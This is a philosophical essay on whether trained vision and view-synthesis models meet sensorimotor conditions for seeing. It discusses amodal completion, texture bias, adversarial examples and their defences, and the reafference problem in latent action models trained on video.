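Suppose a photograph shows a plain white mug at eye level, with no visible handle. The mug is 8 centimetres across and its handle, if it has one, sticks out 3 centimetres, so the handle's outer edge is 7 centimetres from the mug's central axis. If the handle points φ degrees away from straight back, its outer edge lies 7 sin φ centimetres to one side of the axis. For a thin handle and a distant camera, the mug hides the handle as long as this distance is less than the mug's 4-centimetre radius, which is true up to about 35° either way.

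Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of what looks like a mug with its handle hidden behind it, and asks for the view after a half-turn. The handle could appear anywhere across the width of the mug, or there may be no handle at all, since the photograph could show a beaker. The model might return a mug with its handle pointing straight at the camera, then one with the handle well to the left, then a plain white cylinder. All three fit the photograph. The photograph doesn't favour one angle within the hidden range over another, though photographers' habits might. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* makes the same point about the brain, which could complete a hidden object in infinitely many ways.

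This makes accuracy hard to measure. Researchers often compare a generated view with a real photograph from the same position, pixel by pixel, and average the squared differences. Suppose the mug's handle is equally likely to be in any of five places that don't overlap, and leaving it out gives an error of 1. Drawing it in the wrong place then gives an error of 2, because it is missing where it should be and present where it shouldn't be. A model that draws a sharp handle in one of the five places at random will be wrong four times in five, so its average error is 1.6, which is worse than leaving the handle out. A faint smear in all five places, each at a fifth of full strength, has the lowest error, 0.8 (0.64 for the true place and 0.04 for each of the other four), even though no mug looks like that. Researchers therefore also measure how realistic the pictures are and how well the views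 of one object agree with each other.

Views generated separately can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose one in ten such objects is a beaker with no handle. If the user asks for a half-turn and then, in a fresh request, for a quarter-turn, then in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) one picture will show a handle and the other will not. Developers can make the views consistent by generating them together or by feeding earlier outputs back into the model, but the views may still all be wrong about the mug.

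Programs that complete partly covered objects, such as a mug behind a cereal box, raise the same difficulty. Some predict only the outline of the covered part. The usual score divides the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area they cover together. It measures agreement with the one object that was actually there, so a different but equally plausible outline scores lower. Other programs paint in the covered part, which means giving every pixel a colour. People don't seem to do this. *From Michotte Until Today*, on the psychology of completion, holds that the parts people complete behind other objects have no visible brightness, colour or texture.

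A person can look for a mug's handle when she needs to know where it is, so she doesn't have to settle its position in advance. If the handle points directly away from her, she can turn the mug or move about 35° around it to bring the handle's edge into view.

### Whether a requested camera change is a movement

Unlike the image encoders, view-synthesis models take a change of viewpoint as an input, and they have learned a law that links such changes to changes in appearance. A good one can produce samples from the set of distortions that O'Regan and Noë identify with a shape's visual quality.

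There are two reasons to deny that the request is a movement: the user chooses it, and it brings in no new light from the mug. If two mugs look identical from the front but only one has a handle, the model receives the same picture of each, so a request for a half-turn draws on the same range of possible views. The generated picture therefore adds no information about the actual mug beyond what the first picture gave. A person who walked round both mugs would see which one had the handle. In this respect, asking the model for a new view is more like imagining a walk round the mug than taking one.

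A defender can reply that the theory never required actual movement. According to a passage of *Action in Perception* quoted by Briscoe (2008), a viewer who sees a tilted plate as circular has to understand how its apparent shape would vary with her "(possible or actual) movements". In a later summary of the book, *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë (2008) writes that people can see something in a time too short for any movement. He also writes that by sensorimotor skills he means an understanding of how sensory stimulation changes as a result of movement, not the ability to control what one sees. On that definition, the defender says, a model that can correctly predict the result of any camera change has the understanding, regardless of who requests the change.

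This reply deals fairly well with the point about new light. Someone who sits still and looks at a tomato receives no light from its back, yet the back is still present to her. So the fact that the model receives no light from the far side of the mug shows that the generated picture is not a second look at the mug, but it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks whatever presence requires.

The reply is weaker on whose movements matter. Noë's definitions nearly always refer to the perceiver's own movements. In an earlier summary, also called *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) contrasts paralysed people, who still understand what moving their eyes would do, with an imaginary creature that is completely inert. He argues that this creature, whose sensations have never depended on its movements in any familiar way, would lack the knowledge that perception needs. A view-synthesis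 model resembles the inert creature more than the paralysed people. It receives the camera change as a few numbers alongside the picture and has never been able to move the camera itself.

The model also lacks the distinction behind Noë's two-way condition. For a single object on a blank background, moving the camera halfway round the object gives the same picture as turning the object halfway round, apart from the lighting, and the same numbers describe both. A person treats them as very different events, because she walks round the object in one case and watches it turn in the other.

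Even if the model grasped viewpoint perfectly, its output would not count as presence. The generated picture shows the far side of the mug in full view, whereas the puzzle was how the far side can be present while out of view. If anything in the model corresponds to presence, it must be in how the model processes the first picture, before anyone asks for another. A reasonable candidate is the range of views the model is ready to produce at that stage, which is close to what the expectation version of the theory describes. But a person's expectations also affect what she does, for instance when she reaches behind the mug for the handle, while the model's readiness affects only the pictures it returns.

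A person looking at a photograph of a mug is closer to the model's situation than a person looking at a mug on a table. She can't bring the mug's back into view by moving her head, and if the mug had turned round after someone took the picture, she would not see the difference. Neither of Noë's conditions holds for her or for the model. The pictured mug surely still looks solid to her, and a sensorimotor theorist has to attribute this to her past dealings with real mugs. The difference between her and the model then lies in how each learned what a change of viewpoint does. She learned much of it by moving, and could check what she expected against what she saw.

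A robot could use a view-synthesis model in much the same way. It could request a picture of an object turned halfway round, drive to the other side of the table, and find that the real object lacks the handle shown in the picture. Generated worlds that a user steers don't allow this check, because each step produces another generated picture.

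## Adversarial examples and texture bias as evidence that trained networks do not see

Image networks make some mistakes that people hardly ever make, and the psychologist Heleen Slagter thinks passive training may be to blame. Slagter (2023), in *Perceptual learning in humans*, suggests that networks may classify by texture "because they never had to interact with objects", a task for which overall shape matters. Her aim is to improve models of human vision, but her suggestion can be extended into an argument that networks don't see:

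1. The networks' errors show that they track the surface statistics of pictures rather than objects.
2. They do this because they have never acted on objects.
3. So they do not see.

The conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that anything which tracks surface statistics for this reason does not see.

### How to fool a network

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to change a model's output. If f(x) is the category that a network assigns to a picture x, then x + δ is an adversarial example when f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), although no pixel value has changed by more than a small amount ε. A simple way to find δ is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014:

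δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L(x, y) is the network's error on x when the right answer is y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would raise the error, and the method shifts every value by ε in the direction that does. In Goodfellow's best-known example, a network labeled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, though the picture looks the same as the original to people. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and pulls any value that has moved by more than ε back to that limit.

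Such faint changes work because there are so many pixels. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). In a simplified network, the score for "gibbon" might be just a weighted sum of these values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, would then raise the score by about 5.9 if every change were in the helpful direction. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.015. Over small changes to the image, real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

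### A cat with an elephant's skin

*Texture bias* is a tendency to classify a picture by surface pattern rather than by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with the *cue-conflict test*, in which a program redraws a photograph of something from one category with the texture of something from another. ResNet-50, then a standard classifier, gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for an ordinary photograph of a cat. When elephant skin filled the cat's outline, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

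The test measures *shape bias*, the percentage of answers that match the picture's shape rather than its texture, ignoring answers that match neither. On 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, people scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Three other networks scored between 17% and 43%. All four networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

### Whether networks track only surface statistics

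"Elephant" is not clearly a wrong answer for a picture of a cat shape with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues told their participants, "There is no right or wrong answer." The test measures whether shape or texture determines the answer when the two conflict, and a network that answers by texture may also have registered the shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds three objections. The texture often included bits of shape and colour. It also filled the background, so the images contained more texture than shape. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

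They removed one kind of clue at a time instead, and measured how much of their original accuracy the networks and human participants kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when a smoothing filter reduced the texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% and the 20 human participants kept 76%. But by their own measures, the filter left about half of the texture at nearly the same setting, so the 80% is weak evidence that the network can do without texture. They also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them. And a network that depends on ears and wheels still isn't tracking whole cats and cars, so the first premise could still hold with "local parts" in place of "texture".

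Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested more directly whether models recognise whole shapes. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it names both correctly, which with nine categories would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Since both pictures contain the same pieces, a model can't score well by recognising the pieces alone.

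The best of 86 models came close to human scores, and these top models were all passive. They were versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, the last two of which learn from images with text. One SigLIP model scored 78%, while a classifier with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored 24%. When Doshi and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between distant patches in the middle layers of a DINOv2 model, its score fell sharply, so the model was using the overall arrangement of parts. The first premise is therefore false of some passive networks, at least if tracking objects means recognising them by the arrangement of their parts.

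Adversarial examples give it better support. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs to fool one network, relabelled them with its wrong answers, and trained a second network on them. The second network classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns that correlate with the categories, although people don't notice them. But resistance to attack differs from a grasp of whole shapes. Doshi and colleagues found that training networks to resist attack raised their shape bias but barely improved their scores on the rearranged pictures.

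### Whether passivity is to blame

A simpler explanation of texture bias is that texture was enough for the task. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't use the spatial relations between distant patches. On ImageNet, its five best guesses included the right answer 70% of the time, against 93% for ResNet-50. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. The small-patch network's score fell to 10%, while a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures, without acting on anything, reached a shape bias of 81%.

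Later models reached a high shape bias without training on repainted pictures. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a picture, had the generator remove it once for each category name, and chose the category whose result was closest to the original. Imagen's shape bias was 99%. Jaini and colleagues suspect that the noise hides fine texture and leaves the overall outline. This seems to be part of the explanation, since both training and testing a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%.

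Language can also affect whether a model relies on shape or texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape in image networks trained with language guidance. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that changing the prompt alone can shift vision-language models towards shape or texture without much change in accuracy. Neutral prompts gave results close to those of shape prompts, so these models seem to use shape by default but also have texture information available. Such a bias is poor evidence about what a model can detect, because it depends on how the question is phrased.

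The infant-vision experiments challenge the second premise more directly, because they imitate a child's visual development but leave out the child's actions. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of how eyesight changes from birth to age 25. They used them to degrade ordinary labelled photographs during training, so that the network began with blurred pictures with little colour and no faint contrasts, and later received clearer ones.

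A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34%. The version of the infant schedule that most favoured shape raised this to 90%. A network trained on another version reached 70% and classified slightly more photographs correctly than the normally trained one (65% against 63%). In separate runs, contrast mattered most. The contrast schedule alone gave a shape bias of 73%, the blur schedule alone gave only 41%, and all three schedules together gave 85%. Presenting the same degraded pictures in a random order worked less well.

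These networks were also better at finding shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. The shape-favouring version named 36% of them, against 9% for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on repainted pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, named 15% and 21%. Networks therefore seem to learn something about whole shapes from the infant schedule that they do not learn from repainted pictures, although 36% is low for a task that people find easy.

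Lu and colleagues compare their networks' early shape bias with that of two-year-olds, but the comparison is loose. Developmental psychologists usually show a child an unfamiliar object, give it a made-up name, and ask which other objects share the name (*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, 2022). This task measures how children extend a new word, whereas the cue-conflict test uses familiar categories.

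A second infant-vision project had much weaker results. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks on unlabelled video from a child's head camera, also starting with blurred, greyish pictures. The networks' shape-bias scores ranged from 19% to 45% on just three categories, though the researchers describe these biases as human-like. For one of the four networks, the gain over standard training was 0.1 percentage points.

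| Viewer | How it learned | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ordinary life | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Repainted photographs | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 57% or 80%, depending on the prompts | Jaini and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | Four billion images | 87% | Jaini and colleagues |
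| Parti, Stable Diffusion, Imagen | Generating pictures from text | 92%, 93%, 99% | Jaini and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs on the infant schedule | 70% to 90% | Lu and colleagues |
| Four smaller networks | Head-camera video, degraded at first | 19% to 45% | Cai and colleagues |

None of these networks acted on anything, so passivity can't be the whole explanation of texture bias. Slagter could reply that animals learn about shape by moving, and that engineers have to find substitutes for this. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) provide some evidence for this reply in *Computational origins of shape perception*. They simulated an agent that moved around a bare chamber and turned its head while an object rotated in front of it, and recorded 80,000 images from its viewpoint. They then trained separate networks on the recordings to give similar codes to frames close together in time, and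 tested whether the networks grouped new objects by shape or by colour.

Before training, the networks grouped objects by colour. After training on the full recordings, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. Shuffling the frames prevented this, and removing the agent's head movements or the views it collected while travelling from one place to another mostly prevented it too. In one restricted condition, 4 of 10 networks of the same size learned to group objects by shape, compared with 9 of 10 trained on the full recordings. These networks were transformers, which have few built-in assumptions about how images are laid out. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, learned to group objects by shape in every condition except when the frames were shuffled.

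The simulated agent's movement clearly helped the transformers, which did not move themselves. It was a means of supplying varied views in a connected order, which a recording can preserve. Slagter's evidence from human learning also supports the role of action less than it seems to. She notes that adults who practise on one visual stimulus often fail to transfer what they learn to another orientation or position, and that transfer improves when the training lets them form an abstract rule. Forming a rule is active in a sense, but it doesn't require moving.

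### Foveas, moving cameras and attacks

An attack on a still picture is usually designed for one exact framing, and a moving eye keeps changing the framing. In 2015, Yan Luo and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that applying a network to a different region of an altered picture often reduced the effect of the attack. This defended against attackers who had not planned for a change of region. Anish Athalye and colleagues later showed how an attacker can plan for changes of view, by choosing the alteration that works best on average over many viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a toy turtle that a standard classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles, so moving around it would not have helped a network that judged each view separately.

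Choosing viewpoints and combining them may work better. *Embodied Active Defense*, a 2024 paper, trained a system to move its camera to get more views before deciding. It tested the system against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker attaches to a face or an object, and reported much better resistance after a few moves. This is decent evidence that active vision can help against one type of attack, though an attacker could presumably design patches that account for how the camera moves.

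Some of the benefits of a human-like eye don't depend on moving it. The fovea, the small central area of the retina, is where colour vision is sharpest. Pandey and colleagues filtered recorded video so that only the centre of each frame kept its colour, and removed the other artificial alterations they had used in training. Networks developed shape-based codes when the coloured area was about as small as in human vision, but not when it was larger. (Systems that choose where to direct a fovea belong with glimpses and zoom tools.)

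Lu and colleagues made passive networks, with neither a fovea nor a moving camera, much more resistant to attack by changing what they learned from. With the infant schedule, accuracy at the highest attack strength tested rose from 17% to 40% against the fast gradient sign method and from 11% to 39% against projected gradient descent, though the networks still misclassified most images at that strength. The results against "black-box attacks" matter less here because those attacks were random noise, not chosen to fool a network.

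### From errors to not seeing

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow from the errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Nobody infers that the person can't see the lines, and psychologists use such illusions to study how people see.

Adversarial changes also affect people a little. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues flashed photographs for less than a tenth of a second and found that alterations designed to fool networks also made people choose the wrong category more often. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked at two altered copies of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the alterations were very faint.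 These effects are far smaller than those on networks, but they occur in people who have spent their lives moving around, so a history of action doesn't make a perceiver immune.

A sensorimotor theorist may also be unable to use the human scores in the cue-conflict test as the standard that networks fail to meet. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and O'Regan and Noë doubt that recognition under such conditions is seeing in the normal sense. If they are right, the 95.9% doesn't measure normal seeing.

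The errors are much better evidence that networks differ from human vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, the article Slagter was commenting on, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that such differences are widespread. Researchers often call deep networks the best models of human object recognition because the networks predict people's errors and brain activity well. Bowers and colleagues object that the usual benchmarks average over pictures that vary in many ways at once, so a network can predict well while using different features from people. They want experiments that change one thing at a time, and claim that networks account for almost none of the findings from these.

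In another commentary on the article, Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so one network's failure does not show that all networks fail. The spread of scores in the table supports them. It does not resolve the objection to benchmarks, which also applies to Jaini and colleagues' finding that Imagen's mistakes coincided with people's more closely than earlier models' mistakes did. The dispute is about whether networks are good models of human vision, but a system can be a poor model of human vision and still see, as octopuses presumably do.

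Errors on adversarial and texture-swapped images could show a lack of sensorimotor mastery only if they concerned the effects of movement. But no movement of the viewer shifts 150,000 pixel values by tiny amounts in just the directions that harm a particular network, or gives a cat the skin texture of an elephant. The successes of passive training don't show mastery either, because a network with perfect shape bias might not have learned how a step to the left would change the image. Failures under a change of viewpoint, such as those of robots whose cameras have been moved, are more relevant. The generators that Jaini and colleagues tested had near-human shape bias but were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and tilting the head rotates the image in the eye in roughly the same way.

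## Change a system causes and change it only observes

When a person turns her head, the image of the room slides across her retinas. It would slide in much the same way if she kept still and the room turned. If she couldn't tell these events apart, she could hardly learn how her own movements change what she senses. O'Regan and Noë imagine a neural network that has an eye-mover and gets its notion of self by distinguishing the changes it causes from those it only observes. Most video comes without a record of who moved what, so a model that learns from it has to make this distinction from the images alone.

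### Why a fly can turn round

Physiologists call neural input *afference* and neural output *efference* (Hershberger, 2023). In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) added the terms *reafference*, for sensory change that an animal's own movement causes, and *exafference*, for sensory change with any other cause.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt worked partly with hoverflies. If a striped drum rotates around a hoverfly, the fly turns with it, which keeps the stripes steady on its eyes. Inside a motionless drum the fly turns freely, even though its own turning also sweeps the stripes across its eyes. If it reacted to this sweep as it does to a moving drum, it would turn straight back. To test whether the fly is blind to motion while it turns, they twisted a fly's head through 180°, which reverses the direction of the sweep. The fly then spun round and round, so it must have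 been responding to the stripes.

Their best-known explanation is the *efference copy*. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), the nervous system keeps a copy of the motor command and uses it to predict the sensory change the movement should cause. A comparator then compares this prediction with the change that occurs. If they match, the change was reafference, and any difference is exafference. This would explain why the scene seems to jump when someone gently pushes the side of her eye with a finger, since the eye moves without the usual command to its muscles.

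A year later, Mittelstaedt pointed out that the fly's behaviour didn't require an efference copy. *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* (2022) attributes the idea of the copy to von Holst's limited knowledge of negative feedback, in which a device acts to close the gap between what it senses and a target. A fly could turn without subtracting anything by changing the target from "no sweep" to "a sweep of 30° per second" and letting feedback turn its body. But its response would still depend on the turn it was trying to make, which the light reaching its eyes does not reveal.

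### A bar, a camera and one equation

Suppose a camera slides along a rail and films a bar that can slide along a parallel rail. If the bar is at position p and the camera at position c, the bar appears in the frame at p − c. With the bar at 5 and the camera at 2, it appears at 3. In the next frame it appears at 2.

The shift of −1 could mean that the camera moved from 2 to 3 or that the bar moved from 5 to 4. Both could also have moved, the camera by +3 and the bar by +2. The shift in the frame equals the bar's movement minus the camera's, which is one equation with two unknowns. A better camera or a larger network wouldn't help, since the frames are identical in every case.

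A system that knows what it told the camera to do can solve the equation:

| Command to the camera | Expected shift | Observed shift | Difference, which is the bar's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move by +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Move by +3 | −3 | −1 | +2 |

This works only if the camera moves as commanded. If it jams on a command to move by +1 while the bar moves by −1, the expected and observed shifts still match, and the system wrongly classifies the bar as stationary.

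The system must also have learned how commands change the picture. If it chooses its commands without regard to the bar, it can learn this by averaging over many moves, because the bar's own movements cancel out. If a camera operator instead always keeps the bar in the centre of the frame, the shift is always 0, and someone who studied the footage with a full list of the commands might conclude that the commands did nothing.

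### The same flow for a walker and a watcher

People seem to use information about their own movement even to see shape. A film of a slowly turning bent wire, taken from far enough away that perspective doesn't matter, fits two shapes equally well, the wire itself and a version with near and far parts swapped that turns the opposite way. A viewer in front of a screen has no particular reason to prefer either. But if she walks 10° around a motionless wire and receives the same moving image, the true shape is at rest, while the reversed shape would have to turn 20° in the direction she is walking.

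People who move round an object can perceive a different three-dimensional shape from people who watch it turn, even when both receive the same *optic flow*, the pattern of motion in the image. Wexler, Panerai and colleagues (2001) showed this in *Self-motion and the perception of stationary objects*, contrary to what vision scientists had long assumed. The active observers' perception depended on *extraretinal* information about self-motion, which doesn't come from the light at the eye. Wexler, Lamouret and Droulez (2001), in *The stationarity hypothesis*, say that this information strengthens motion cues for objects that stay still relative to the world. Colas suggests that the visual system assumes objects stay still, and prefers the interpretation in which the object moves least.

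Extraretinal information can come from the inner ear and muscles as well as from motor commands, so these results don't by themselves show that the brain uses an efference copy. *Depth perception by the active observer* (Wexler and Van Boxtel, 2005) provides better evidence that commands play a role. It reviews evidence that preparing and carrying out an action can affect three-dimensional perception even when the action doesn't change the view.

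This is good evidence that movement affects what people see, but much weaker evidence that perceiving requires movement, because the passive observers also saw a three-dimensional structure.

### What the background reveals

The bar is an unusually hard case because nothing else is in the frame. If the wall behind it had ten marks, a camera move of +1 would shift all ten by −1, while a move of the bar alone would leave them where they were. A viewer who can assume that the wall is fixed could therefore tell whether the camera or the bar moved without knowing any command.

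The psychologist James Gibson made this point about optic flow. As Koenderink (1986) explains it, the flow due to an observer's own movement depends on the slope and distance of surfaces, not on what the objects are. The images of the objects serve only as markers that make the flow visible. The flow can therefore carry information about both the layout of the scene and the observer's path through it.

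The psychologist Richard Held, whose work Bermejo and colleagues review, took a stricter view, claiming that only an organism that takes account of its own motor signals can factor out the effects of moving objects and of being moved. Li and Warren (2000), in *Perception of heading during rotation*, give a reason to doubt this. They found that people could perceive their path from the flow alone while their eyes turned, as long as the scene was densely textured and had plenty of parallax and at least one reference object. Earlier studies, which had suggested that people need extraretinal information when their eyes turn at 2° to 5° per second or faster, used only sparsely scattered dots.

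So a passive model could learn a lot about camera movement from ordinary video, much as VGGT estimates camera positions from photographs. But it has to assume that the background is at rest, which can be false. Train passengers, for example, often feel that their own train has started to move when the one beside it pulls out. The pictures also don't determine overall scale, because doubling every distance in the scene along with the camera's movement leaves them unchanged.

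Whether a change is reafference depends on what caused the movement, so even a perfect estimate of how the camera moved doesn't settle it. A bus passenger can see that she is travelling forwards, but she isn't driving. Koenderink notes that an active observer controls the optic flow. Neither the passenger nor a model watching her video can control it.

### Guessing the missing actions

Robot developers would like to train robots on the enormous supply of video that comes without recorded actions. A *latent action model* tries to fill in the actions as follows:

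1. An inverse model takes two successive frames, o and o′, and compresses the difference between them into a short code, z.
2. A forward model takes o and z and predicts o′.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the prediction as accurate as possible.
4. Developers train a robot policy to produce the right z for each frame, then use a small set of examples with recorded actions to translate z into motor commands.

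The code z is meant to stand for the action. It has to be short because the inverse model could otherwise copy the whole second frame into it. In the bar example, the frames contain 3 and 2, so z might be −1, and the forward model predicts 3 − 1 = 2. The prediction is perfect, but z is the same whether the camera or the bar moved.

The general difficulty appears in a simple equation:

o′ = o + q(a) + ε

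Here q(a) is the change that the agent's action a causes, and ε is *exogenous change*, which doesn't depend on the action. The forward model already receives o, so any new information about q(a) or ε must reach it through z. The training score depends only on how well the model predicts the frame, so it rewards a code for representing ε just as much as for representing q(a).

Suppose z is a single number. A robot arm's movement contributes a change with variance 1, and a curtain blowing behind it contributes an unrelated change with variance 4. The average squared error is 4 if z describes the arm, because the curtain remains unpredicted, but only 1 if z describes the curtain. Training therefore makes z encode the curtain.

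Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, prove a general version of this for models built from linear maps. If neither kind of change is correlated with the first frame, training is equivalent to applying principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to q + ε. When ε = 0, z captures the action fully without any labels, as long as it has at least as many dimensions as the action. In simulations with other agents in the scene, the model still learned the action first when the others' effects were half as strong as the agent's own. When the others' effects were twice as strong, the model learned those first, and changing the number of dimensions in z could not keep them out.

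The same analysis implies that expert demonstrations are less useful than they look. If a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the forward model can predict the action from o, so z does not need to encode it. Zhang and colleagues recommend footage in which people behave more randomly.

They count a shaking camera as noise, which may surprise a sensorimotor theorist. In video from a head-mounted camera, much of the camera's movement comes from the wearer moving her head, so the resulting change in the image was reafference for her, though it is noise for a developer who wants to know what her hands were doing. What counts as "exogenous" therefore depends on whose actions, and which of them, the model is supposed to recover, and the training score doesn't specify either.

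### A theorem and a swapped robot

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, make the problem more precise by separating the agent's state from the *exogenous state*, which is everything in the scene the agent doesn't control. They prove that if the exogenous change varies in every direction of the observation space, then z depends on the next exogenous state in every linear model that minimises the prediction error.

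The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best model's z did not depend on the exogenous state in the second frame. The forward model can use z to adjust its prediction in certain directions, and the exogenous state affects the second frame in some of them. The original z doesn't capture this effect, so some error remains. A different inverse model could make z record exactly how far the second frame differs from the forward model's starting prediction in the directions z can adjust. With the same forward model, the error in those directions would fall to zero and the error elsewhere would stay the same. The new model would have lower total error, so the original wasn't the best.

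The theorem shows that z always contains some exogenous change, but someone could still recover the action from z, since a long enough code can carry both. The theorem also assumes linear models and changes that add together, whereas developers use neural networks.

Lee and colleagues therefore tested LAPA, a nonlinear latent action model for robots. They used recordings of a robot arm and copies in which a program had replaced the arm with a different robot making the same movement. They gave the inverse model a first frame with the original arm and a second frame with the replacement, then gave the forward model the same first frame and the resulting z. If z had encoded only the movement, the forward model should have shown the original arm in its new position. Instead, it produced something that looked like the replacement.

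Compared with the original arm's true next frame, the output had roughly five times the squared error of an ordinary prediction (7.3 decibels worse). Compared with the replacement's next frame, it had only about one and a half times the squared error of an ordinary prediction of that frame (1.9 decibels worse).

This is strong evidence that z carried information about how the second frame looked. It is less direct evidence about curtains and passers-by, because robots don't normally change bodies between frames. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) saw no sign in their experiments that inverse models copied the whole next frame, so the extent of the problem probably varies with the model and the data.

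### How few labels are enough

Nikulin and colleagues used four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, with moving background videos, a shaking camera and changing colours. They improved an existing latent action model in several ways, including lengthening its code z from 128 numbers to 8,192. They reasoned that a model that can't tell actions from noise can do no better than encode everything. The real actions became much easier to extract from z, but agents trained on these codes still performed poorly.

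They then revealed the true action for about 2.5% of the data and trained the model to predict it from z. Performance rose about fourfold, to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the score of an agent that learned from every true action. In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulations, which are simpler and less realistic, labelling just 1% of the data was enough to make z follow the actions despite strong noise. When Nikulin and colleagues trained on video of three bodies and used labels from a fourth, the result was no better than training on the labels alone.

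A hypothetical film of two blocks shows why so few labels help. Each block jumps left or right at random, one controlled by a person off-screen with a joystick and the other by a motor. The film would look the same if the blocks swapped roles, so no amount of it can show which block the person controls. A short record of the joystick's movements can, because the motor's block has a 1 in 2 chance of matching the joystick at each step, and only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it ten times in a row. A model can learn how the blocks jump from the film, so it needs the labels only to identify the block the person controls.

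Nikulin and colleagues also report a theorem by Dipendra Misra and colleagues (2024) about *sample complexity*, the number of examples needed to learn something. The theorem concerns learning a description of the scene that contains exactly what is needed to control the agent. When exogenous noise is correlated with the actions over time, learning this description from video alone requires, in the worst case, exponentially more data than learning it from video with recorded actions. The theorem does not cover latent actions, but Misra and colleagues conjectured that they face the same difficulty, and Nikulin and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

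Another remedy, besides action labels, is to limit what the model has to predict. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) trained a latent action model to predict only the agent's pixels, which a separate program found from a box around the agent in the first frame. On the same four bodies with distractions, this raised the score from 0.08 to 0.36, compared with 0.57 for a model trained with action labels. The method assumes that the agent and the distractions mostly occupy different parts of the picture. It also relies on outside help, because the box identifies which moving thing is the agent.

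Lee and colleagues compared remedies on real robot footage. They measured a simple probe's error in predicting the arm's change of position from z, where an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. The error was 0.42 with standard training and fell to 0.12 when the model was trained to predict the actions as well. Replacing raw pixels with DINOv2's features reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.32 without any action labels, presumably because those features respond less to irrelevant changes. None of the models did better than guessing for the arm's rotation or grip.

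### A mapping or mastery

What a recording leaves open depends on what one may assume about the scene:

| Assumption | What the frames can then settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| None | How the picture changed | Whether the camera or the object moved |
| A rigid background at rest | The camera's path, except for its scale | What caused the camera to move |
| Only the agent's actions change the scene | The actions, under arbitrary names | Which motor command produces each action |
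| Other things change too, and more strongly | How the scene as a whole tends to change | Which of the changes are the agent's |

Recorded commands can fill most of the gaps in the last column, even if another agent issued them. The joystick record works just as well for a model that never touches a joystick. Another agent can therefore supply the information about actions that passive video lacks here, which counts against the assumption that mastery of sensorimotor contingencies can come only from moving. Moving still has an advantage, because a system that chooses its own commands can break the kind of correlation that the camera operator created.

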